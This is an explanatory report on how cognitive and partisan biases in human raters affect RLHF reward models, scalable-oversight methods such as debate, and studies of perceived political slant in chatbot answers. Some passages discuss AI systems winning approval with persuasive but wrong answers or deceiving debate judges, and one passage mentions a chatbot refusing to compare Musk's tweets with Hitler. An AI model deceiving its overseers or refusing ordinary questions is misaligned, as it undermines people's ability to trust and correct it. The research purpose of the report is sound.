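# Human cognitive biases and the reliability of human feedback in training and evaluating AI systems

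## Where do human judgments enter AI training, and what makes one biased?

Human feedback in AI development consists of people's judgments of a system's outputs, which developers use to train or test the system. For example, someone might compare two answers from a chatbot or decide whether a claim it has made is true. Developers rely on these judgments because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). But the judgments can also carry political loyalty, wishful thinking and misplaced confidence into the system. Psychologists have studied these errors for decades, but Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues complain in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that researchers have rarely applied the literature on judgment to open-ended text, such as a chatbot's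 answers, even though they take it as given that the known distortions contaminate the feedback used for commercial systems.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks whether closing schools slowed the spread of Covid-19. A rater, a person who labels, scores or compares AI outputs, is shown two answers. In answer A, closures probably slowed the spread somewhat, but studies disagree about how much, and researchers struggle to separate the effect of closures from that of other measures taken at the time. In answer B, which is two crisp sentences long, closures achieved nothing. Suppose also that A is more accurate, but the rater chooses B.

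In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that popularised the method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) stored the two outputs and the person's preference between them, but not the reasons for it. They counted a tie as half a vote each way and discarded pairs that the person could not compare. Our rater may have preferred B because it was brief, because it sounded sure, or because people who vote the same way as the rater think the closures were a mistake, and the record would be identical in each case. Raters prefer fluent wrong answers often enough that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the usual errors in preference data.

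Developers then use the click in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the AI system. The reward model is a separate network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers fit it to the raters' comparisons so that chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

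Developers put a model between the people and the chatbot mainly to save human labor. Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots, which need far more practice than anyone could watch. Their contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared video clips a second or two long, spending three to five seconds on an average pair. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this work was enough for most of the tasks, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. Because each label helps set the scores of many outputs that no person will see, a bias in the labels can affect those scores too.

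To get from clicks to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, hidden scores for how good each one is. σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes one half, large positive numbers approach 1 and large negative numbers approach 0. The parameter β measures how consistently people pick the answer with the higher reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the better answer nearly every time. With β = 1, a rater picks the better answer 73% of the time when the rewards differ by one point and 95% of the time when they differ by three. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF researchers call people who choose this way "Boltzmann-rational" and β the rationality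 parameter. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the current model scores A one point above B, it gives B a 27% chance of being chosen, so a click on B produces a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.31 for a click on A. After a click on B, the fitting procedure reduces the loss by slightly raising B's score and lowering A's, whether or not B is true.

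The formula allows for random human error, but not for mistakes that lean in one direction. Horter, Markham and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) that a fixed β treats every departure from the true scores as uniform random noise. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people slip at a constant rate even when the better option is obvious. This caps the probability of a correct choice at 95%.

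### Verdicts on whether an answer is true

People also judge AI output by reading a single answer, or an argument for it, and deciding whether the answer is correct, often stating how confident they are. Researchers use these verdicts to test models, and developers can also use them for training. A verdict is right or wrong regardless of the judge's taste in prose.

The judge may know much less than the system. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked a model's summaries of passages with no time limit and still missed over half of the critical errors. They add that a reward model fitted to human approval can therefore reward outputs that people rate highly but that are not good. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) goes further and treats human approval as no indication of correctness on research tasks that are hard to supervise.

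Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge, who picks a winner. On the school-closure question, one AI would defend A and the other B, each with an incentive to expose the weak points in the other's case. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer. Experimenters usually assign that answer so that it is right half the time, so a judge who always believes the AI will score 50%. Consultancy serves mainly as a comparison, showing how judges do when no opponent contradicts the AI. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would itself give, which is closer to ordinary chatbot use, and a judge who always believes it will score exactly as well as the AI.

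### A thousand raters who err, two ways

Bias is error that leans the same way across judgments, unlike noise, which is error that averages out. A hypothetical case shows how much the difference matters.

Suppose 1,000 raters each judge the same 100 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair is correct, and every rater gets 30 pairs wrong. If the mistakes fall at random, independently for each rater, any given pair gets about 700 correct votes, almost always between 670 and 730, and the majority is right on all 100 pairs. If all the raters get the same 30 pairs wrong, perhaps because the false answer in each agrees with a belief they share, the vote is unanimous on every pair but wrong on those 30. Adding another thousand raters of the same kind would not correct these errors.

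Raters in the two populations are equally accurate, so testing each rater's accuracy could not distinguish the groups. Measuring how often raters agree with each other would make the biased group look better. Random mistakes narrow the gap between the reward model's scores for the true and false answers, but the true answer still scores higher, whereas the shared mistake reverses the order.

Real raters fall somewhere between these populations. Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can be correlated across raters, and give the example of people who have to choose text that satisfies certain constraints and come to prefer evasive answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of bias. It examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent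 raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The reversals do not prove that the excluded raters were wrong. Chance would also produce some reversals where a prompt has few raters, but random error should not move the average that far.

Standard practice makes it hard to see when raters lean one way. Halpern and colleagues observe that the usual approach treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth. Many prominent projects then keep only the majority's choice from each set of votes, so a 51% majority is recorded the same way as a 99% one. Even without that step, the composition of the pool matters. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that Bradley–Terry fitting, given unlimited data and no limit on the scores the model can assign, ranks answers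 by how often a randomly drawn rater would prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. A different pool of raters can therefore produce a different ranking of answers about school closures, even when the facts are the same.

### Priors, wishes and confidence

A *partisan prior* is a belief that a person holds before seeing the evidence and that fits their political or group identity. For example, a voter might assume that the new city budget is wasteful because the other party wrote it. The assumption may be correct. A prior is only a starting point, and people need one to interpret evidence at all.

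*Motivated reasoning* is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, beyond what one's prior beliefs justify. For example, a buyer who loves a house dismisses the surveyor's warning about damp as boilerplate, but would have taken the same warning seriously for a house they did not care for. An observer who sees only the conclusion will have trouble telling whether it came from a wish or from prior beliefs.

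*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek, notice or credit evidence for what one already believes more than evidence against it. A person can have this bias without wanting the belief to be true. For example, a commuter who is sure that the bus always comes late remembers the late mornings and forgets the punctual ones, even though she would prefer to be wrong.

*Calibration* is the match between how confident a person says they are and how often they are right at that level of confidence. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A friend who says they are "90% sure" of the way but is right only 60% of the time is overconfident. Poor calibration can occur with or without any of the other three, and it is especially harmful when a developer gives more weight to people who sound certain.

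All of these could have influenced the rater's choice of B. The rater may have already believed that closures failed, or wanted that to be true. They may have skimmed A for its concessions, skipped the rest, and then felt more confident than was justified.

### Are people good enough as judges?

Irving and Askell (2019), both then at OpenAI, made this a research question in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They studied debate, a method that rests on the hypothesis that the best strategy for winning before a human judge yields true and useful answers. The debaters are trained only to win, so the quality of their answers depends on what persuades the judge. A good judge can follow and check an argument that they could never have produced, and debate then gets better answers from the judge than direct questions would. A judge with strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and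 then reject the argument that shows what is wrong with it, in which case the best debater is a malicious one.

On this account, debate would amplify the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses, so it would work above some threshold of ability and fail below it. Irving and Askell call the threshold only an intuition. It might differ widely from question to question, or the range between success and failure might be very large. They also did not know which side of it people fall on, and could not have learned this from any advance in machine learning. They extend the worry to groups by citing Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote is more accurate than the individual judges if they are slightly better than chance, and less accurate if they are slightly worse. If 1,000 independent judges are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. If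 they are each right 45% of the time, the majority is wrong about 99.9% of the time.

Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people in every role, because AI systems of 2019 could not hold a real debate in natural language. Two people, one of them lying, would argue before a judge who did not know the answer. The experimenters would need to know the truth, the false answer would have to be plausible, and the debaters would have to know more than the judge. In an informal trial about theoretical computer science, the layperson in the room believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never found out. In the next debate, judges could ask questions, and all of them picked the honest side. Irving and Askell do not present these anecdotes as data, but they suggest that the format of a debate can matter as much as the judge's intelligence.

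The paper cites forecasting as a reason for some hope. Philip Tetlock's research found amateurs who outperformed many professionals for years, and brief training in probability improved people's accuracy one to two years later. Perhaps "superjudges" could be found or trained in the same way. The main risk the paper describes is a false positive. Humans may lie badly because they lack practice, so honesty could win in laboratory experiments even if it would lose to an AI that lies well.

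Seven years later, the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, explicitly draws on Irving and Askell's paper. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda calls the problem "systematic human error" and lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among its sources. Irving and Askell asked whether people are good enough judges, whereas UK AISI assumes their judgment is flawed and asks how to design a process that still rewards good outputs. Open problems in the agenda include whether developers could give less weight to labels from poorly calibrated raters, whether raters would do better if they discussed a case first, took longer over it or questioned the model, and whether raters assisted by a weaker AI ignore it or follow it uncritically. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £27 million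 in total funding for alignment research in general and names cognitive science among the fields of the first 60 grants.

The agenda also assumes that each output has a quality which someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it yet. This assumption suits the question of whether closures slowed a virus, but it suits less well a question the user may well ask next, which is whether the closures were worth the harm they did to children. Informed people can disagree about that without any of them being wrong. One of the agenda's more attractive ideas is to pool the judgments of many raters, but this works only to the extent that their mistakes are independent, and raters who share political views may well make the same mistakes.

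## Do people with different politics judge the same AI answer differently?

People with different politics do judge the same AI answer differently, but how much depends on the answer. When an AI argues one side of an issue, Americans on that side rate its answer higher than their opponents do, by more than a quarter of the rating scale. When it presents both sides, the gap almost disappears.

Some researchers give the same texts to people with different politics and compare the ratings. They can measure how far the groups differ but cannot explain why, because Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, religion, what they read and much else. Other researchers change only the party named as the source of a text. They assign the party names at random, so a reliable difference in the ratings must be due to the name. Neither approach can show that a rating is wrong. To show that, researchers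 have to compare people's labels with answers they know to be correct.

### A slant that both parties see

In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. They asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs and judge which way they leaned, which produced 180,126 judgments, or about 18 per person. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, the raters saw anonymised answers, so they could not react to a company's name.

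One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. The answer from a model made by Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, favoured abolition on the grounds that it would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters thought it leaned left.

Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed on the direction of the slant in AI answers, but Republicans thought it was more severe. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so some of these slants must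 have been slight. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's.

The Democrats' ratings are more informative than the Republicans'. People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, a widely replicated finding called the hostile media effect. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) expect the effect to apply to AI answers too. It could explain why Republicans saw the answers as left-leaning, but not why Democrats did. Still, agreement between the parties does not prove that the models treated either side unfairly. A rater might call an answer left-leaning simply because Democrats tend to hold the view it expresses, however good the arguments for that view.

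Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. Raters then perceived less slant, especially if they were Republicans, and thought the answers were better. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. On the death penalty, a Google model's answer under this instruction included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that the states remained divided. Overall, the neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". This makes the result harder to interpret, because raters may have responded to the cautious tone as well as to the fuller set of arguments. Hall suspects that a model with a just-the-facts tone might come across as biased.

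Hall describes a later round of the research, on models released by late summer 2025, in his essay *AI's Political Architecture*. Republicans again saw the most left-wing slant, but Democrats also saw one in three of the five major models. Republicans rated the quality of Republican-slanted answers higher than other people did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted answers, but both groups and independents gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant.

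Hall concludes that Americans on the whole do not want an AI that echoes their politics. That may be true, but ratings of slant and quality are unlikely to be independent. People may be less inclined to call an answer slanted if they like it, in which case answers rated as unslanted would score well partly because people already liked them.

### One-sided and balanced answers

Stray and colleagues measured how much approval of AI answers differs by politics, rather than how slanted people perceive the answers to be. They recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, an online research panel, aiming for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates. The sample was younger than the US population and included a higher share of women.

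Each participant gave their position on four of 20 issues, such as whether abortion should be legal. For each issue, they then read one AI answer and rated how much they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response" and "I can trust this AI". In total, participants read an answer 29,736 times and gave 208,152 ratings, seven per reading.

The researchers grouped people by their position on the issue rather than by party. Most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others, and opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main left–right divide. A study that compares only Democrats with Republicans will therefore miss some of the disagreement between raters.

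The questions came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some politically charged. Five models answered each question in their default style. One of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. The researchers limited the length of the answers and removed bold type and headings, so that people would react to the politics more than to the presentation.

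The table gives average agreement with "I approve of this AI response" across the 20 issues. A score of 0 means strong disagreement, 0.5 is the midpoint, 0.75 means agreement and 1 means strong agreement.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Conservative minus liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
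| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |

(The researchers rounded the scores and the differences separately, so Llama's figures do not quite add up.)

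One step on the five-point scale is worth 0.25, so the two sides were about one step apart on a one-sided answer and half a step apart on GPT-5.4's default answer. Once the researchers accounted for which side a person was on, characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity made almost no difference.

The results for individual issues are less certain than these averages because each of the eight kinds of answer had about 186 readers per issue, or about 93 on each side if opinion was evenly split.

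Grok's result seems to conflict with the earlier research, in which raters put models from xAI, Grok's maker, among the most left-leaning. But the two projects tested different versions of Grok on different questions and measured different things. An average near zero can also hide a lean on particular issues. Liberals approved of Grok's answers more than conservatives did on abortion and a universal basic income, but less on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

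Stray and colleagues propose a definition of political neutrality based on the average approval of the two sides, s₁ and s₂. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and the neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Without the frontier condition, an answer that both sides disliked equally could count as neutral. Grok's answers were on the frontier for only one of the 20 issues, while the balanced answers were on it for 17 and met the full definition for 12.

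Approval fell by less than 10% on average when people read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side, although conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberals' by 14% on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these larger drops to people who objected to any inclusion of the other side. Another possibility is that GPT-5.4 chose weaker arguments for one side, even though both sides got equal space. Strong dislike of balanced answers was rare. Only 4% of readings produced an average score of 0.25 or less across the seven statements, compared with 14% for one-sided answers. Some people who disliked the balanced answers complained of false balance.

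People thought an answer that argued only for their own side was about as fair as a balanced one. On average, agreement that "This AI response is fair" was no more than 2% lower for the balanced answer. Stray and colleagues treat this as good news because it means that balance barely lowers ratings. For a developer, it also means that asking raters about fairness may not produce a judgment independent of their politics. Ratings of all seven statements were positively correlated, and the researchers concluded that the statements measured one underlying attitude.

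The figures also give a rough idea of how lopsided a pool of raters must be before it rewards a one-sided answer. If a fraction p of the raters are on the liberal side, the liberal argument has an average score of 0.47 + 0.28p and the balanced answer one of 0.68 + 0.01p, so the liberal argument wins once p exceeds about 78%. The conservative argument wins once the conservative share passes the same threshold. This calculation assumes that raters comparing two answers would choose the one they approve of more, and it averages over issues that differ widely. On abortion, where conservatives objected to balance much more strongly, a smaller conservative majority might be enough.

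### Politics and toxicity labels

Raters also label text as toxic or harmless, often to train systems that detect abuse. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) reports two online studies in which people of varied backgrounds and politics labeled posts this way. The posts included anti-Black language, vulgar language and African American English, a dialect that is not offensive in itself.

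More conservative participants were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. People who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs showed the same pattern. If conservatives were harder to offend in general, they would have given both types of post lower ratings. A developer could correct for a consistently lenient group by adding a constant to its scores, but here that would improve the ratings for one type of post and worsen them for the other.

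The study compared groups, so it cannot show that conservatism caused the ratings. Political leaning and racist beliefs may overlap, and either could be related to how often a person hears the dialect. The raters also judged posts, not AI answers, but developers ask raters much the same question when they want to know whether a chatbot's output is harmful, and one group's views can enter a product through the labels. In a case study, Sap and colleagues found that a popular toxicity detector's scores reflected only particular beliefs about what is toxic.

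### The same sentence under a different party's name

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested whether a party's name changes how people classify a statement. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and removed anything that revealed the source. A typical statement committed the party to "a modern and objective immigration policy", which almost any party could have written. They attributed each statement at random to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party, or left it without a name. Ten coders each classified all 200 statements as positive about immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear.

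Coders were 22 percentage points more likely to code a statement as "positive" when it carried the Greens' name than when it carried no name. They were 19 points less likely to code it as "neutral or unclear" and only 3 points less likely to code it as "negative". The name therefore mostly changed how coders read statements they would otherwise have found neutral or unclear, and they may have been making sensible use of what they knew about the party.

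Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, reanalysed the original data with an ordered logistic regression, a model for ranked outcomes such as negative to positive. In the version that controlled for each statement, the Greens' coefficient was 1.18, so their name multiplied the odds of a more favourable code by e^1.18, or about 3.3. The Freedom Party's coefficient was −0.92, so its name cut those odds by about 60%. (The journal's abstract reports the opposite effect for the Freedom Party, but the coefficients leave little doubt that the effect was negative.) The two centrist parties' names had no detectable effect, but the standard errors were large enough that the experiment could have missed either name raising or lowering the odds by about a third.

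The experiment kept the wording the same and assigned the names at random, so it shows that the names themselves changed the codes. Comparing Democrats with Republicans could not establish this. The experiment does not show how the coders' own politics affected their coding, and ten people would be too few to compare left-wing coders with right-wing ones.

The reanalysis also tested no new people. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the experiment with AI annotators, which also responded to party names, but that is evidence about models, not human raters. They also cite a meta-analysis in which Webb Williams and colleagues (2023) found partisan and gender biases in coding tasks but warned that the results generalise poorly. For example, gender biases among American coders did not appear among Dutch ones. The Austrian figure of 22 points should therefore not be applied directly to Americans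 who rate chatbots.

In AI feedback, the name of the model or its maker is the closest equivalent to a party's name. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall hid that name, as did Stray and colleagues, so their results show how people respond to an answer's text alone. Ordinary users know which chatbot they are using, and some have opinions about the company or its owner. The Austrian result gives some reason to expect these opinions would affect their ratings, most when the answer is vague.

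### Slant and accuracy

None of these studies shows that a rater made a factual mistake. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall concentrated on questions about values, where people can accept the same facts and still disagree. Stray and colleagues did the same, asking whether people favour a carbon tax rather than whether the climate is changing. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, so that seeking approval from both sides would push models towards the truth, but they leave testing this to future work.

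Raters can see an accurate answer as slanted and an inaccurate one as neutral. In the school-closure example, the accurate answer credited closures with some effect and the inaccurate one with none. If Democrats are more inclined to defend the closures, raters might well see the accurate answer as left-leaning. A developer who then trained the model to remove the perceived slant would make it less accurate. Hall accepts the general point, telling Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that matters of fact may need to take priority over perceptions of slant. His essay gives the example of Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 declined to say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more.

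Some evidence suggests that political loyalty has less influence on simpler judgments. *Partisan Vision* (Roush, Sood and Theodoridis, 2023) used two experiments and a survey to test whether partisans see different things in simple visual tasks, and found that the effect was generally small. Rating a political answer leaves far more room for interpretation, so this result does not contradict the larger gaps found elsewhere.

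Studies of crowd fact-checking come closer to measuring how people judge truth. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022), Allen, Martel and Rand studied Birdwatch, a programme in which Twitter users flagged misleading tweets and rated each other's explanations. Users were more likely to evaluate a tweet negatively, or rate an explanation as unhelpful, when its writer was from the other party. Partisanship predicted these judgments far better than the content of the tweets and explanations did.

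Even this does not show that the flags were wrong, because Birdwatch users chose which tweets to evaluate. Suppose Democrats flag only false tweets by Republicans, and Republicans flag only false tweets by Democrats. Party would then perfectly predict who flags whom, even though every flag was correct. The two groups would also complement each other, since each would look for errors the other did not want to find. Stray and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Martel, Allen, Pennycook and Rand, *Political Motives Help Rather than Hinder Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, as evidence that this kind of partisan process can be effective.

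## When a rater favours their own side, is that bias, prior knowledge, a value or no opinion at all?

Suppose a Democrat and a Republican compare the two answers about school closures, and each chooses the one that suits their party. The Republican may have discounted the evidence in answer A because he disliked where it led. He may instead have read it fairly, but started from a belief that closures did little. He may have treated the task as a vote on what chatbots should tell people, or he may have had no opinion and clicked because the form required an answer. (Some people also give their party's answer just to cheer for their side, which paying them for accuracy can reduce.)

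Each explanation calls for a different response. A developer would want to correct motivated reasoning, give better evidence to a rater whose prior beliefs are wrong, count a value as a vote and discard a random click.

### Wanting a conclusion

Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the standard account of motivated reasoning, distinguishes people who want an accurate conclusion from people who want a particular one. The second group also want to seem rational, so they look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer and reach the conclusion they want only if they find one. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but men's coffee drinking made no difference to how convincing they found it. Heavy drinkers of both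 sexes presumably knew about the same amount about coffee, but the article gave only the women a reason to worry about their health.

If Kunda is right, clear evidence should leave less room for motivated reasoning. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, found a case of this in Partygate, the scandal over gatherings British government staff held during Covid-19 lockdowns. Even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower after a video of the scandal emerged unexpectedly during a nationally representative survey. They may still have lowered their ratings by less than the evidence warranted, so the drop does not rule out bias.

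Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the best-known experiment on how people treat mixed evidence. They gave 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against, two invented studies each, one finding that executions deterred murder and one finding the opposite. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which method produced which result. Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it used. After reading both studies, they said their views had become stronger.

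In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic gave 1,111 Americans a problem with a correct answer. Some saw the results of a fictional trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream can seem to work if one looks only at the largest number. Others saw the same four numbers presented as data on crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. By swapping the labels, the researchers could make the correct answer favour either side of the gun debate.

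People with better numerical skills did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, partisans were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people accept the tempting wrong answer when they like it and do the arithmetic when they don't. If so, hiring more numerate raters would make a developer's labels more partisan.

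Later studies have not supported that last conclusion. Connor and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 746 Western Europeans and a problem about immigration. They reproduced the bias towards congenial answers but did not find that it was larger among numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, separated people's political identity from what they already believed about the facts. Identity still affected their reasoning, but cognitive sophistication magnified only the effect of prior beliefs. *Bayesian or biased?*, by the same three researchers, compared people's updated beliefs with those that unbiased reasoning would produce,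 and found that more analytic people came closer to them. These studies give developers little reason to avoid numerate raters.

### Two judges who reason well and still disagree

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises the two designs that produced most of the evidence. In one, researchers keep a study's methods the same but vary whether readers will like or dislike its conclusion, as Kahan and colleagues did with the handgun data. In the other, they attribute the same information to a party readers like or to one they dislike. Both changes are meant to alter only what readers want to believe, but they also alter how surprising the information is and how much readers trust it. Either of these could affect the judgement of an entirely impartial reader. The Austrian coding experiment has the same ambiguity.

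A small example shows how far prior beliefs alone can go. Two judges assess the claim that school closures slowed the virus. One starts out 80% sure that it is true and the other 20% sure. Both then read a result that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the sound way to update:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

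The first judge's odds go from 4:1 to 12:1, which is a probability of 92%. The second judge's odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, which is 43%. If a developer asks whether the claim is true, the first judge says yes and the second says no, even though both gave the same evidence the same, correct weight. One of them may still have had a poor reason for their starting belief.

A third judge also starts at 20% but treats the evidence as nearly worthless, only 1.1 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She ends at 22% and gives the same verdict as the second judge, so the developer cannot tell from the label that she is the biased one. The developer would have to ask each judge for a probability before and after seeing the evidence, then divide the later odds by the earlier ones. The result is 3 for the second judge and 1.1 for the third. Dan Kahan makes the same distinction in his post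 *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm (PMRP)*, where he describes motivated reasoning as a process in which a person's group identity determines how much weight they give new evidence.

Measuring a judge's probability before and after she sees the evidence is necessary but not enough. Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that one also has to know how much weight the evidence deserved. In the example, the correct figure was set at 3. With a real study or a chatbot's argument, the third judge could say she had good reason to distrust the source, and nobody could refute her from the two probabilities alone.

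Distrust of a study can itself follow from a prior belief, because a result that contradicts what someone has reason to believe is some evidence that the study went wrong. Suppose both original judges think there is an even chance that a study is sound. A sound study would support the claim 75% of the time if the claim is true and 25% if it is false, while a worthless study would support it half the time either way. If the study supports the claim, then by Bayes' rule the judge who was 80% sure of the claim should now think there is a 57% chance that the study is sound, and the judge who was 20% sure should think there is a 41% chance.

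So Lord, Ross and Lepper's students could have preferred the study that supported their view without any wish to be right about the death penalty. Their stronger views afterwards are harder to explain this way, because in the simple model two equally credible studies with opposite results should leave both judges' views unchanged. But the students only reported how they thought their views had changed. Miller and colleagues (1993) again found biased ratings of the studies, but little sign of polarisation when they compared attitudes measured before and after.

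*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) generalises the objection. It shows that, in a natural model of a person who wants both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion, there is always an unbiased person with different priors who would hold the same beliefs after seeing the same information, whatever that information is. Under that model, comparing how Democrats and Republicans react to evidence cannot reveal whether either group's beliefs are influenced by the conclusion it wants.

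### Designs that separate motives from priors

One way to separate bias from prior knowledge is to give people information that should not change how much they trust its source. *The Fake News Effect* (Michael Thaler, 2020) reports experiments in which people answered factual questions with a median guess, a number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then got a message saying that the truth was above, or below, that number. By their own estimate, an honest source and a dishonest one were equally likely to have sent it, so the message was not evidence about the source's honesty. People still put more trust in messages that supported what they wanted to believe. Different priors cannot easily explain this, because each person's median guess already reflects their prior.

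Few chatbot answers resemble those messages. Little and Nunnari's test works with ordinary political information and varies the order in which people receive it. An unbiased person who learns two facts should end up with the same belief whichever comes first. A partisan who already knows that her party supports a proposal might dismiss the arguments against it as she reads them, but she can't dismiss them for that reason while reading if she learns the party's position only afterwards.

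The researchers showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans six real ballot propositions, such as a Colorado plan to introduce ranked-choice voting. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present it as a Democratic or a Republican cause. Participants said how likely they were to vote for each one, read the endorsements and a reason for or against it in random order, and then answered again.

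Many of the usual signs of bias appeared in the experiment. People rated a reason about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale if it agreed with their initial view, and their own party's endorsement influenced them more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. But the endorsement had no more effect when it came first. Its estimated effect was one point smaller in that case, a difference well within the range of chance. There was also no sign that people remembered information better when it suited their views.

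In a second experiment, the researchers left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Having a case to argue seems to have distorted how people read the information, whereas learning their party's position did not.

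The first experiment does not rule out partisan motivated reasoning. The test assumes that people do not reassess a reason once they learn which party supports the proposition. If they do, the bias would appear in both orders and the comparison would not detect it. The propositions also had support in both parties, so people probably cared less about them than about abortion or immigration. The experiment does show that ratings of arguments can look biased even when a stricter test finds no motivated reasoning. Many other studies treat such ratings as evidence of motivated reasoning. A rater's task is closer to the first experiment when it only involves choosing between two answers, but having to write a defence of the choice may make it more like the second.

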